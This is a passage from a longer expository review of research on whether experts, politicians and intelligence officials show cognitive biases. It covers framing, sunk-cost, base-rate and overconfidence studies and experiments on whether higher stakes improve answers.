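
People can also repeat a choice many times without losing a bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Economic Field Experiments Complement Understanding of Judgment Bias* describes List's work with data from 600 million sessions on the ride-hailing app Lyft. Cutting a price from $8 to $7.99 increased demand about as much as a 50-cent cut would be expected to. Passengers see such prices constantly, but an ordinary ride would not show them that they had overreacted to one cent.

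### Whether skill carries over to the laboratory

People can also be skilled at a familiar problem and fail at an unfamiliar one with the same logic. Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016), in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, studied writers, commentators and executives at the American sports network ESPN. The experts estimated a team's chances of winning a basketball play-off series, which goes to the first team to win four games, and each of the seven possible games in it. The chances for the individual games imply a chance for the series. For example, if the games are independent, a team with a 65% chance in each of its four home games and a 45% chance in each of its three away games has a 64.1% chance of winning the series. The experts' estimates for the series differed from the implied figures by an average of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for readers of ESPN's blog.

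Six months after the last of these play-offs, 44 of the experts considered seven jars of black and red marbles. They estimated the chance of getting at least four black marbles when drawing one from each jar. Each expert's jars had the same percentages of black marbles as the chances that expert had earlier given a team of winning each game, so the calculation was the same. But the average error was 13.5 points, compared with 6.6 for the matching basketball forecasts. The experts would have come closer by repeating the percentage of black marbles in the first jar. When every jar held 95 black marbles and five red ones, 60% of the experts answered 95%. The correct answer is 99.98%, because at least four of the seven marbles drawn would have to be red to leave fewer than four black.

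*Expertise in the Field Fades in the Lab*, a summary of the same research, mentions low motivation as a possible explanation. Green and colleagues thought this unlikely because the typical expert spent about nine minutes on the task and the average error fell from 15 points in the first two rounds to 11 in the next two. The experts had chosen the basketball probabilities themselves, and Green and colleagues could not rule out that this made the probabilities easier to keep consistent.

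In basketball, too, the experts' judgments were more coherent than the readers', but not necessarily more accurate. On the two series that both groups predicted, the experts had a Brier score of 0.318 and the readers 0.341. Both did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But the underdog won both series, so these 11 games are weak evidence of how accurate the experts usually are.

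Other tests of whether skill transfers from real games to laboratory games have given conflicting results. Green and colleagues review experiments on professional footballers, who need to be unpredictable when they take penalties. One team found that footballers mixed their moves well in a card game that rewards unpredictability. Another researcher reached the opposite conclusion from the same data, and a separate experiment found that footballers did as badly as everyone else.

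Chess grandmasters have played the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or let the total payoff grow. A player who reasons backwards from the last move should stop at once, although both players gain if they continue. In one study, all 26 grandmasters stopped immediately when playing one another, while in another, all 16 continued. Green and colleagues point out that the game, unlike chess, allows profitable cooperation, so a grandmaster who continues has not necessarily reasoned badly.

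Construction executives bid too low in a laboratory auction as often as students did. They may have avoided this at work by using rules that they couldn't apply in the laboratory. But later interviews suggested that construction firms can often amend or cancel a bid that turns out too low, so the executives may never have needed to learn to avoid such bids.

An expert who fails a laboratory puzzle may therefore still do well at work. How far this explains the errors of professionals in earlier experiments depends on how closely the task resembled their work. It could explain the results for the Chicago traders, who staked money on an artificial gamble, and Green and colleagues raise this doubt about that experiment. It is a much weaker explanation for the estate agents, who valued a real house. It might also explain why doctors misjudged a hypothetical disease, but not their poor estimates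 for routine cases. Anyone who makes this argument needs evidence that the experts perform well at work, as Green and colleagues had for the consistency of the basketball forecasts. A laboratory task can also make experts look better than they are, as it did with the judges who set bail on paper.

### Questions to ask about a job

The first question about any job is how many comparable cases the person has judged, and years of service are a poor measure of that. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. The firefighters may have fought hundreds of fires without seeing one like it.

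It also matters how soon people learn the outcome and whether they learn it in every case. A loan officer eventually sees which borrowers default, but never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. Intelligence analysts may get good feedback on short-term judgments, and the confidence they gain can carry over to long-term forecasts, where feedback is late and ambiguous.

Someone also has to record the predictions and their outcomes. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days, it will rarely rain on fewer than 60 of them. Within months, a written record can reveal an error that people relying on memory would miss.

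For rare events, even a perfect record may be of little use. Suppose that one official puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%, and that each year is independent. If the first is right, the chance of no disaster in a 40-year career is 67%. If the second is right, it is 96%. Forty years without a disaster therefore favour the lower estimate by odds of only about 1.4 to 1, although the estimates differ tenfold.

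An unprecedented event has no past cases, so practice on such events can't have removed a bias. That doesn't prove the official has one. A good record on shorter, more common questions would be some evidence of skill, but the basketball experts' trouble with the marbles is a reason to test whether that skill carries over.

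## Comparing politicians and officials with the public

Politicians get much worse feedback than card traders or weather forecasters. A law may take years to have an effect, and so much else changes in the meantime that a legislator can rarely tell whether it worked. Under Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, there is little reason to expect politicians to have unlearned their biases on the job. Researchers have tested this by giving politicians and officials the same tasks as other people.

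The most informative design is the paired experiment, in which researchers run the same randomised experiment on an elite or expert sample and on ordinary people. For example, if a new wording raised support for a policy from 40% to 60% among the public and from 70% to 80% among legislators, its effect would be 20 percentage points on the public and 10 on legislators, a gap of 10 points. Legislators would also support the policy more than the public does under either wording, but that difference of opinion does not measure how easily wording sways them.

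### The pooled experiments

The best-known summary of such experiments is Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). It covers 26 studies that tested both ordinary people and political elites, meaning current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar figures. The studies contained 162 treatments, such as a change of wording or an extra piece of information. In 39 cases (24%), the effect on the elites differed significantly from the effect on the public.

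Some of those differences were probably flukes. At the usual threshold, 5% of comparisons between identical groups will show a difference by chance, or about eight in 162. Kertzer applied a standard correction that limits the share of flukes among the differences it accepts. Differences remained significant in 19 of the comparisons (11.7%), and he concluded that elites and the public do not differ significantly 88% of the time.

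In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) read all the studies and checked whether this result depended on what Kertzer had included. They removed 23 treatments that were not real tests. Twelve of these came from a study of newspaper opinion pieces and concerned issues the pieces had not discussed. They then combined similar treatments within the same study, which makes the estimates more precise and real gaps easier to detect.

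| Treatments compared | Number | Significant elite–public gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's treatments | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| Without the 23 unsuitable ones | 139 | 16 (12%) |
| With similar treatments combined | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Of these 90, elites interviewed in person | 52 | 10 (19%) |
| Of these 90, more than 50 elites tested | 69 | 18 (26%) |
| Of these 90, clear effect on the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
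| Of these 90, clear effect on the elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

Kertzer's result holds up in most of these checks. Even with similar treatments combined, fewer than a quarter show a gap with the public. Results were also similar in face-to-face interviews, where an assistant can't answer for the politician, as may happen in an online survey.

The last two rows are more troubling. Only 28 treatments had a statistically significant effect on the public and only 30 on the elites, and gaps were common among these treatments. Of the treatments with no significant effect on either group, 7% showed a gap.

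Guntermann and Lenz give these two counts out of 162 treatments in their abstract and 139 in their main text, but the notes to their charts indicate that the counts come from the combined set of 90. If so, about a third of the treatments clearly affected each group. With either of the larger totals, the share would be about a fifth.

Most of the treatments had no detectable effect, and such treatments are weak evidence that elites and the public are alike. If an article changes nobody's mind, its effect is zero among both legislators and voters, but that match doesn't show whether the two groups would respond equally to an article that did change minds.

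Small samples make this worse. If a researcher splits 100 legislators between two wordings, the estimated effect has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Suppose the wording shifts the public's answers by 30 points and legislators' answers by 15. Even with an enormous sample of the public, the researcher would find no significant difference between the two groups about two times in three.

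The 63% figure is off in the other direction, because selecting significant effects also selects estimates that are too large by chance. If a treatment truly moves both groups by 10 points, the effect on the same 100 legislators will be significant only if the estimate reaches about 20 points, twice the true figure. Of all such experiments, 5% would show a false gap between the groups, but of those with a significant effect on the legislators, about one in six would show one. If the treatment had no effect on anyone, nearly every experiment with a significant result among the legislators would show a false gap.

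Picking treatments by their effect on the public carries less of this risk when the public sample is large. So 43% is probably a better guide than 63%, though it is based on only 12 cases out of 28. The true rate of gaps among treatments that work is likely well above Kertzer's 12%.

For cognitive biases, the re-analysis gives more support to the view that elites resemble everyone else. Guntermann and Lenz noticed that many treatments tested well-established psychological biases, so they repeated the count without them. Before correcting for multiple tests, 32 of all 90 treatments showed a gap between elites and the public, as did 27 of the 66 that remained. That means only five of the 24 bias treatments showed a gap (21%), against 41% of the rest. Some of the 24 may have shown no gap only because they affected neither group.

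When elites and the public differ, the elites do not always do better. In one of the experiments, ordinary people expected voters to reject candidates who support political violence, whereas politicians thought that supporting it might, if anything, help a candidate.

### Legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave four decision tasks to sitting legislators in three countries and to samples of citizens. They concluded that politicians are as susceptible to common choice anomalies as other people, or more susceptible. The detailed figures in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* are good evidence that politicians are as susceptible, but much weaker evidence that they are more susceptible.

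In the first task, 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens answered the disease problem. When the options described lives saved, 41% of legislators and 36% of citizens chose the gamble. When the options described deaths, 80% of legislators and 71% of citizens did. The framing effect was therefore 39 points for legislators and 35 for citizens. This four-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so legislators could be somewhat less susceptible than citizens or a good deal more. But the 39-point effect is far too large to be due to chance, so winning elections does not make people immune to framing.

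In Belgium the effect was 42 points among both legislators and citizens. In Israel it was 16 points among legislators and 27 among citizens, but only 29 Israeli legislators took part, and their result could be due to chance.

In another task, participants chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. Some read that the first plan was the status quo, and others read that the second was. Among legislators, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was the status quo and 34% when it was the alternative, a difference of 35 points. Among citizens, the figures were 68% and 40%, a difference of 28 points. The 7-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance, and most of it came from Canada, where 76% of legislators and 60% of citizens kept whichever plan was in place. In Belgium, citizens favored the status quo slightly more than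 legislators did.

The sunk-cost task had the largest gap and is the hardest to interpret. Participants read that a government had put $500 million into a loan programme for small businesses and expected to get it all back. The government had recovered $450 million in one version and $300 million in another. The department in charge now wanted another $100 million. About 84% of the 382 legislators said they would vote to extend the programme, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens.

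Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to escalate their commitment. But the department also projected that the extension would return the new $100 million and recover the whole shortfall. After the larger loss, spending $100 million would therefore bring back $300 million. Someone who ignored past losses and believed the projection should vote yes.

A sunk-cost effect should also make people more willing to continue after a larger loss, and that didn't happen. Support among legislators was 86% after the smaller loss and 81% after the larger one. Among citizens it was 72% and 70%, and neither drop was significant. The legislators were more willing to extend the programme, perhaps because they trusted the projection more, but the experiment doesn't show that past spending influenced them more. To show that, it would have needed a version with the same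 offer and no earlier loss.

The remaining task measured patience. Participants chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum after two years. On average, legislators would wait once the later sum reached $14.3 million, and citizens once it reached $14.6 million. Wanting the centre sooner is a preference rather than an error, so these averages are not evidence of bias.

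Inconsistent answers are more revealing, since someone who will wait for $12 million should also wait for $14 million. The main analysis left out inconsistent answers from 89 of 300 legislators (30%) and from about half of the 3,083 citizens. The legislators were more consistent, but the comparison isn't quite fair because researchers interviewed them, while the citizens filled in an online survey and may have paid less attention.

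Legislators are also older than the average citizen and more likely to be men. Sheffer and colleagues repeated the comparisons with citizens of similar age and the same gender, and most of the results changed little.

### Councillors and local budgets

Local politicians are easier to recruit, and several of the larger experiments rely on them. In the Netherlands, 260 students and 211 elected councillors from municipalities of roughly 100,000 to 230,000 people took adapted versions of classic tasks.

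In one task, the councillors read a description of a woman named Vera that suggested she was a feminist. They then ranked three statements by likelihood: she worked at a bank, she was active in the feminist movement, and she did both. The third statement cannot be more likely than either of the others, yet 72% of the councillors ranked it above at least one of them.

That figure is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Only two of the six possible rankings of the three statements put "both" last, so people ranking at random would make the error 67% of the time. A better sign of bias is that 30% of the councillors chose the order the stereotype suggests, with "feminist" first, "both" second and "bank" last, compared with the 17% expected from random ranking. But another 22% chose the reverse order, which the stereotype doesn't explain.

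The councillors' other answers were mixed. They rated an earthquake in the province of Groningen as slightly more likely than a natural disaster of any kind in the eastern half of the country, which includes Groningen, though the difference was barely significant. They avoided a similar error about newspaper headlines. One group estimated the chance that their town would make the front pages for any reason, and another the chance that it would do so because of a terrorist attack. The first group gave the higher figure, as logic requires, and the students' answers showed the same pattern.

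A task about budgets was closer to a councillor's work. Half of the councillors decided how much to spend on dealing with 23 people who were causing a nuisance in their town, and the other half decided how much to spend on dealing with 53. The two groups set aside about the same amount, even though councillors said, when the researchers asked them directly, that the number of people should affect the budget.

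The students did respond significantly to the number, but the difference between the students and the councillors was not significant, so the results do not show that one group is more biased than the other. An effect that is significant in one sample and not in another may be the same size in both.

*Understanding Micro-Level Budgeting Behavior* (2025) reports five experiments with a much larger sample of 1,825 people who deal with municipal budgets in the Netherlands. Anchors and budget labels that should have been irrelevant influenced the amounts participants chose. Participants also overspent on items that had attracted media attention or that the text described in terms of gains. The experiments also tested herding, the tendency to follow what others do, but found no significant effect. They are strong evidence that several biases are present in local budgeting, but they did not compare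 participants with the public.

Not every test on local politicians finds an effect. When 1,291 of them decided which issues should have priority, the order in which they read the evidence made no difference. They paid more attention to the evidence when they had to justify their decision.

### One patient's story against the complaint rate

Politicians often hear personal stories from constituents, and these may influence them more than statistics do. *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on about 300 elected politicians in Chile. They read about Jorge, who had just had treatment at a public hospital. In one version, he had been treated badly and would never go back, but only 1% of the hospital's users complained. In the other, he was delighted, but 20% of users complained. The politicians rated the hospital 4.3 out of 10 in the first version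 and 6.8 in the second.

The ratings followed the story rather than the complaint rate, which is a version of base-rate neglect. But the experiment can't support Cruz's stronger claim that politicians ignore statistics. Each version paired a story with a figure that pointed the other way, so the 2.5-point gap is the effect of the story minus the effect of the figure. The story might have shifted the ratings by 2.5 points and the figure by none, or the story by four points and the figure by 1.5. Cruz acknowledges that the design can show only which of the two had more influence. He left out a control group because he expected few politicians to reply.

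He also gave the task to 1,325 Chilean citizens. They rated the hospital with the unhappy patient 4.8, and those with higher education rated it 5.0, so the politicians had, if anything, given more weight to Jorge's complaint. The groups' ratings of the other hospital did not differ significantly. The comparison with educated citizens is fairer because more than 90% of the politicians had a higher education.

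A second experiment tested the politicians' memory. At the start of the survey, they read about either one man's bad experience with the tax service or the percentage of users who complained about it. Later they wrote down what they remembered, and coders scored their answers from 0 to 2. Politicians who read the story scored 0.79 on average, and those who read the percentage scored 0.59. In a third experiment, politicians were not significantly more likely to choose to read a news item when it was told through personal experience.

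### Civil servants and diplomats

Officials draft many of the options that politicians choose from. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested staff of the World Bank and of the British government's aid department. The staff were highly educated and their employers expected them to follow evidence, yet they showed sunk-cost and framing effects and tended to interpret data in line with their ideology. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the biases.

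The effect of framing may also depend on the stage of the work. In experiments on Italian local public managers, Belardinelli found that framing was more likely to affect how they used performance figures when they were evaluating how a service had done.

In one clear case, diplomats responded more strongly than the public to the same information. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* describes two identical experiments on US State Department employees and ordinary Americans, who judged possible military actions against countries whose features varied at random. The State Department employees were more opposed to attacking democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. Diplomats may have good reasons to care whether a country is a democracy, so this isn't a bias, but it shows that a treatment can have a larger effect on experts because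 they know more about what it means.

### What political experience changes

Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013), in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, argued against assuming that findings on students apply to political elites. In their view, experienced elites bargain more rationally than novices but are also more overconfident. If so, a politician could negotiate better than a student but judge the negotiation's chance of success less accurately, and an average over many biases would hide both differences.

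Politicians and the public can reason in much the same way and still choose differently because they start from different beliefs about the facts. In *Representative policymakers?*, Brunetti and Pourieux (2026) had 760 French local politicians and 655 other people set a tax rate for a group of citizens, and told some of them beforehand what rate the citizens wanted. Compared with the other participants, the politicians believed that citizens wanted lower taxes, and they were more confident in their beliefs. Once Brunetti and Pourieux accounted for these beliefs, only minor differences remained between the two groups' decisions.

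Those beliefs can be wrong in a consistent direction. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, conducted between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. This is a bias in the sense of correspondence, since the elites' beliefs did not match the views the public reported in the surveys. It need not come from any of the classic rules of thumb, because the elites may have been hearing from unusual voters.

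In *The Expertise Paradox*, Pereira and Öhberg suggest how experience could make such errors worse. Politicians who know a subject well are more confident in their own positions on it, so they may discount the opinions of voters who disagree.

But politicians do change their minds when they receive evidence. When politicians in Brunetti and Pourieux's game learned which tax rate citizens preferred, they moved towards it, though they often stopped short of it. Paying them to match it made no difference. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that Brazilian mayors updated their beliefs when they learned the results of research. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers also made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. So politicians who are susceptible to framing in a survey can still respond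 sensibly to well-presented evidence.

### How elite the elites are

The "elites" in these experiments are very different people. The Dutch councillors spend two or three days a week on council work. Of the Chilean politicians, 93% held local office, and only about one in nine of the politicians Cruz contacted gave a usable response. The French sample was entirely local. The World Bank and State Department staff are professionals, but most employees of such organisations advise on decisions that someone else makes.

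Of these groups, the legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel are the closest to national power, but the samples included relatively few of the people in charge. In 2015 the governing Conservatives held 54% of the seats in Canada's House of Commons but made up only 10 of the 46 Canadian legislators listed as participants that year. Belgium's sample included members of regional parliaments.

Seniority may matter less than expected in simple framing tasks. Dutch councillors and members of the national parliament gave similar answers to a framing problem, and the legislators' results resemble those of students from decades earlier. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a new minister, seeing the disease problem alone and for the first time, would be susceptible to the same effect.

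None of these experiments tested heads of government as a group. Besides holding a higher rank than the participants, heads of government have come through many rounds of selection, usually hear several advisers argue before deciding, and may have seen the same choice described in many ways. The participants mostly read a few sentences and answered on their own.

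## Telling an official's own judgment from what an organisation issues

Governments often rely on the work of several people rather than one person's judgment. For example, an intelligence analyst drafts an assessment, and a manager and several colleagues review it before a minister sees it. The analyst and reviewers may each have a bias that doesn't appear in the final document, or the process may add an error that none of them made. In national security, researchers have scored both the probabilities officials give on their own and those in finished reports.

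### Officials answering a survey

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were serving military officers and the rest were civilians. All were studying at one of four institutions that train people for senior posts, such as the US National War College. In most classes more than 90% took part, which limits self-selection.

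Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

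The Brier score shows how much this overconfidence costs. Someone who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time can expect a score of

0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.0057 + 0.3483 = 0.354

An official who always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better. Answers of 90% beat that only if more than 70% of the statements are true. An official who had answered 57% for the same statements would have scored 0.245. The remaining 0.109 comes entirely from overconfidence and is the square of the 33-point gap between 90% and 57%.

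The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.25. The officials knew something about the questions, since the statements they thought likely were true more often than those they doubted. But Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

The officials' overconfidence appeared in virtually any subset of more than 250 questions, and it was stronger for the forecasts, whose answers nobody knew at the time. This makes it less likely that the result came from a choice of surprising facts, which would make almost anyone look overconfident. The officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

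The officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one War College class. Statements given an 80% chance were true 55% of the time in both groups. At 95%, the figures were 62% for officials and 55% for the online group. This small difference means little, because the officials' figures combine many surveys and the online group's come from one. Volunteers in a large forecasting tournament did much better, though on different questions. Events they gave a 95% chance happened 85% of the time.

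Officials were also too ready to believe that a statement was true. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to at most 100% whichever group had killed more, so an unlucky choice of facts can't explain a higher total. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them.

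It is about five percentage points per answer. Taking five points off every answer would turn 90% into 85% and 10% into 5%. The gaps between the officials' answers and the truth would then be about 28 and 27 points instead of 33 and 22. Most of the overconfidence would remain, but it would be about equal in both directions.

A warning that took about two minutes made officials' judgments more accurate. A random group of 689 officials first read that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen the warning (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from more cautious answers. Even the warned group did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment doesn't show how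 long the benefit lasts.

Friedman stresses that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so the results measure their intuitions. He argues that these intuitions still matter because first impressions influence later analysis and officials often have to decide quickly. That is plausible, but the survey can't show how much of the error remains after an organisation has worked on a question.

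### Forecasts in intelligence reports

The error went the other way in a Canadian study of real intelligence work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that a government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months.

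The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. They were underconfident by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes found that the best correction would raise forecasts of 75% to about 90%, and forecasts of 90% to near certainty.

They had left out forecasts too vague to express as a probability and those whose outcome was unclear. Counting the vague ones as 50% raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so the good result doesn't depend on leaving them out.

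American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons show that an organisation's output can also be badly overconfident. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 such assessments from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80% were correct and that accuracy improved sharply over the period. His *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* shows that only 6 of the 14 judgments stated as certain in 1957 and 1958 were right, compared with 29 of 31 between 1960 and 1966. The Brier score for all judgments, calculated from the same tables, fell from about 0.38 to 0.12. The early estimates came from the same system of official review, yet they scored worse than always answering 50% would have.

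Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures, and he checked several other explanations. The share of correct assessments rose from 56% in 1958 to 92% in 1960, although the board supervising the estimates had as many of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958. New spy satellites mostly watched countries other than those where the estimates improved, and the analysts did not become vaguer.

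Learning is a reasonable explanation, but this evidence supports it mainly by ruling out others. The estimates normally looked ten years ahead, so by 1960 the analysts could have seen signs that they were wrong, but not the final results for most forecasts. The early judgments also came from only two estimates, so one mistaken view about the spread of nuclear weapons could have produced many of the errors.

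More recent American reports also did poorly. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that expressed the consensus of several intelligence agencies. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied.

| Probability that readers took from the reports | Forecasts | Share that came true |
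|---|---|---|
| Around 10% | 19 | 21% |
| Around 30% | 29 | 3% |
| Around 50% | 22 | 9% |
| Around 70% | 24 | 33% |
| Around 90% | 5 | 60% |

The reports mostly made events seem too likely, which resembles the officials' readiness to believe that statements were true. Estimates that are too high can be overconfident, such as saying 70% about events that happen 33% of the time, or underconfident, such as saying 30% about events that happen 3% of the time.

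Some of the error may have come from the readers. Their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 forecasts that had at least two readers, and their own opinions seem to have influenced how they interpreted the reports. The researchers also turned vague warnings into precise questions. In an invented example, "widespread violence" becomes a clash that kills at least 100 people within a week. A report could be right about the violence even if no single week was that deadly. But errors were just as large on the 28 questions that kept the reports' looser wording, so the precise wording probably isn't the main problem. Stastny and Lehner suspect the questions were unusually hard.

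### What could reverse the error

The Canadian forecasts came from specialists who had time to study their own region, while the officials answered quick questions on many subjects. Any of these differences could explain why the specialists were underconfident and the officials overconfident.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Mandel and Barnes therefore tested whether easy questions could explain the underconfidence in the Canadian forecasts. They had experts sort the forecasts by difficulty. Contrary to the usual pattern, the harder forecasts were more underconfident, with a median error of 10.6 points compared with 4.4 for the easier ones.

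This is good evidence that easy questions didn't cause the underconfidence within the Canadian set, but it doesn't show that the set as a whole was as hard as the officials' survey. Forecasters who are right 94% of the time are overconfident on average only if their average confidence is above 94%, and the Canadian average was roughly 86%. The analysts did very well even on the harder forecasts. They scored 0.91 on the measure on which senior intensive-care doctors scored 0.85 for predicting survival.

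The analysts may also have been cautious because they were accountable for their assessments and had to defend them to managers and policymakers. Mandel and Barnes cite an experiment in which accountability reduced overconfidence in predictions about personality. The Canadian forecasts were also more underconfident on issues that mattered more to policy, as one would expect if analysts feared being wrong about them. But nobody randomly assigned the analysts to different levels of accountability, so accountability may not be the cause.

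A cautious house style is another possible explanation. The analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they weren't avoiding commitment altogether. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the profession encourages analysts to be informative without overstating their case. Their suggestion fits the data, but they inferred it from the same forecasts it is meant to explain.

The effect of review is also untested. An analyst wrote each Canadian forecast, a manager reviewed it, and other experts often contributed. Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts' first estimates with the final ones, so we can't tell from their data whether the analysts were overconfident at first and their managers corrected them.

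Simple averaging could turn overconfident individuals into an underconfident organisation. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and three analysts have separate pieces of evidence, each of which alone would justify a probability of 70%. Together, the three pieces justify odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If each analyst says 80%, all three are overconfident. But a manager who averages their answers will issue 80%, which is 13 points too low. If all three analysts had the same piece of evidence, the average of 80% would be 10 points too high.

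### Whether discussion helps

Discussion among colleagues can do more than average their answers, because people can share evidence and challenge one another's reasoning. Mandel and Barnes cite a controlled forecasting tournament in which teamwork improved accuracy. World Bank and British aid staff also seemed less biased on some tasks after talking to colleagues.

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, studied three biases that may make leaders more willing to risk conflict: thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it, assuming that a rival's harmful act was deliberate, and tending to gamble when facing a loss, as people do in the disease problem. The biases persisted in small groups. This seriously weakens the assumption that a committee will correct its members, though a small experimental group lacks much of what an agency has, such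 as specialist staff and several rounds of review.

Groups can also make a bias worse. Friedman notes in a review of this research that members who already agree may push one another towards more extreme views, while members with different viewpoints may raise information the others hadn't considered. This may partly explain the mixed results. A forecasting team can learn from a member who knows something new, but if every member is inclined to gamble to avoid a loss, there may be nobody to object.

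The difference between an official's judgment and an organisation's matters when correcting for bias. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to put its chance closer to 60% than 90%, and to adjust other people's advice in the same way. That would have improved most of the survey answers but made the Canadian forecasts worse, because those given as 90% should have been higher. Mandel and Barnes likewise warn other intelligence organisations not to copy the Canadian correction without first studying their own forecasts. Few could do so from existing records, because most do not track their accuracy, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

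## Allowing for money and high stakes

The officials in Friedman's survey lost nothing by answering carelessly, and neither did most of the doctors, judges and legislators who read invented cases. Their errors therefore don't rule out the economists' old reply that people answer correctly when enough depends on it.

Higher stakes could help by making people try harder, or by giving them a reason to learn a method that solves the problem. Suppose a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people first think that the ball costs 10 shillings. A little checking exposes the error, because the bat would then cost 110 and the pair 120. The ball must cost 5. But someone who thinks that a positive mammogram means an 80% chance of cancer can reread the question for ten minutes and find nothing wrong if they don't know that the false positives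 matter. A large reward should therefore remove most biases if they are like the bat-and-ball error, but will mostly make people think for longer if they are like the mammogram error.

### A month's income for a right answer

Enke and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2019, with 1,236 students from the University of Nairobi. Each student worked on two of four kinds of problem: base rates, anchoring, the Cognitive Reflection Test and the Wason selection task. Questions on the Cognitive Reflection Test, such as the bat-and-ball problem, bring a wrong answer to mind at once.

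The Wason task tests whether people can tell what evidence would show that a rule is false. In the abstract version, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the rule is that a card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The student has to turn over 8 and brown, because only an even number paired with brown breaks the rule. In the intuitive version, the cards stand for four people in a bar, one drinking beer, one drinking soda, one aged 16 and one aged 25. The student has to check that nobody under 18 is drinking alcohol. The logic is the same, but it is easier to see that the beer drinker and the 16-year-old need checking.

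The base-rate problems also came in two versions, one with percentages and one with counts of people and a diagram, for a total of six tasks. The anchoring task used the students' phone numbers and birth years to generate a starting number of about 20 or about 80. The students then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

In the first part of the session, the students earned nothing for right answers and did not yet know that a bonus was coming. In the second part, they worked on a different kind of problem for a bonus of either $1.30 or $130, depending on which session they had joined. The larger sum was slightly more than the median student's monthly income.

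The students did try harder for the large bonus. They spent 39% longer on each question than students with the small bonus, who took about as long as they had when unpaid. On the percentage version of the base-rate problems, the average time rose from about five minutes to nearly seven and a half. But the extra time did little for their answers:

| Task | Correct when unpaid | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus (points) | Largest gain within the 95% confidence interval (points) |
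|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, percentages | 11% | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, counts and diagram | 25% | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Wason task, abstract | 12% | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Wason task, bar | 53% | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test, about 0.2 standard deviations, was statistically significant. Even with $130 at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% to 90%. The larger bonus did not weaken anchoring either. For every point added to the starting number, estimates rose by 0.49 points with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one.

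The comparison between the two bonuses is more reliable than the one between unpaid and paid answers, because students were randomly assigned the bonus they could win. The unpaid part always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference between unpaid and paid answers.

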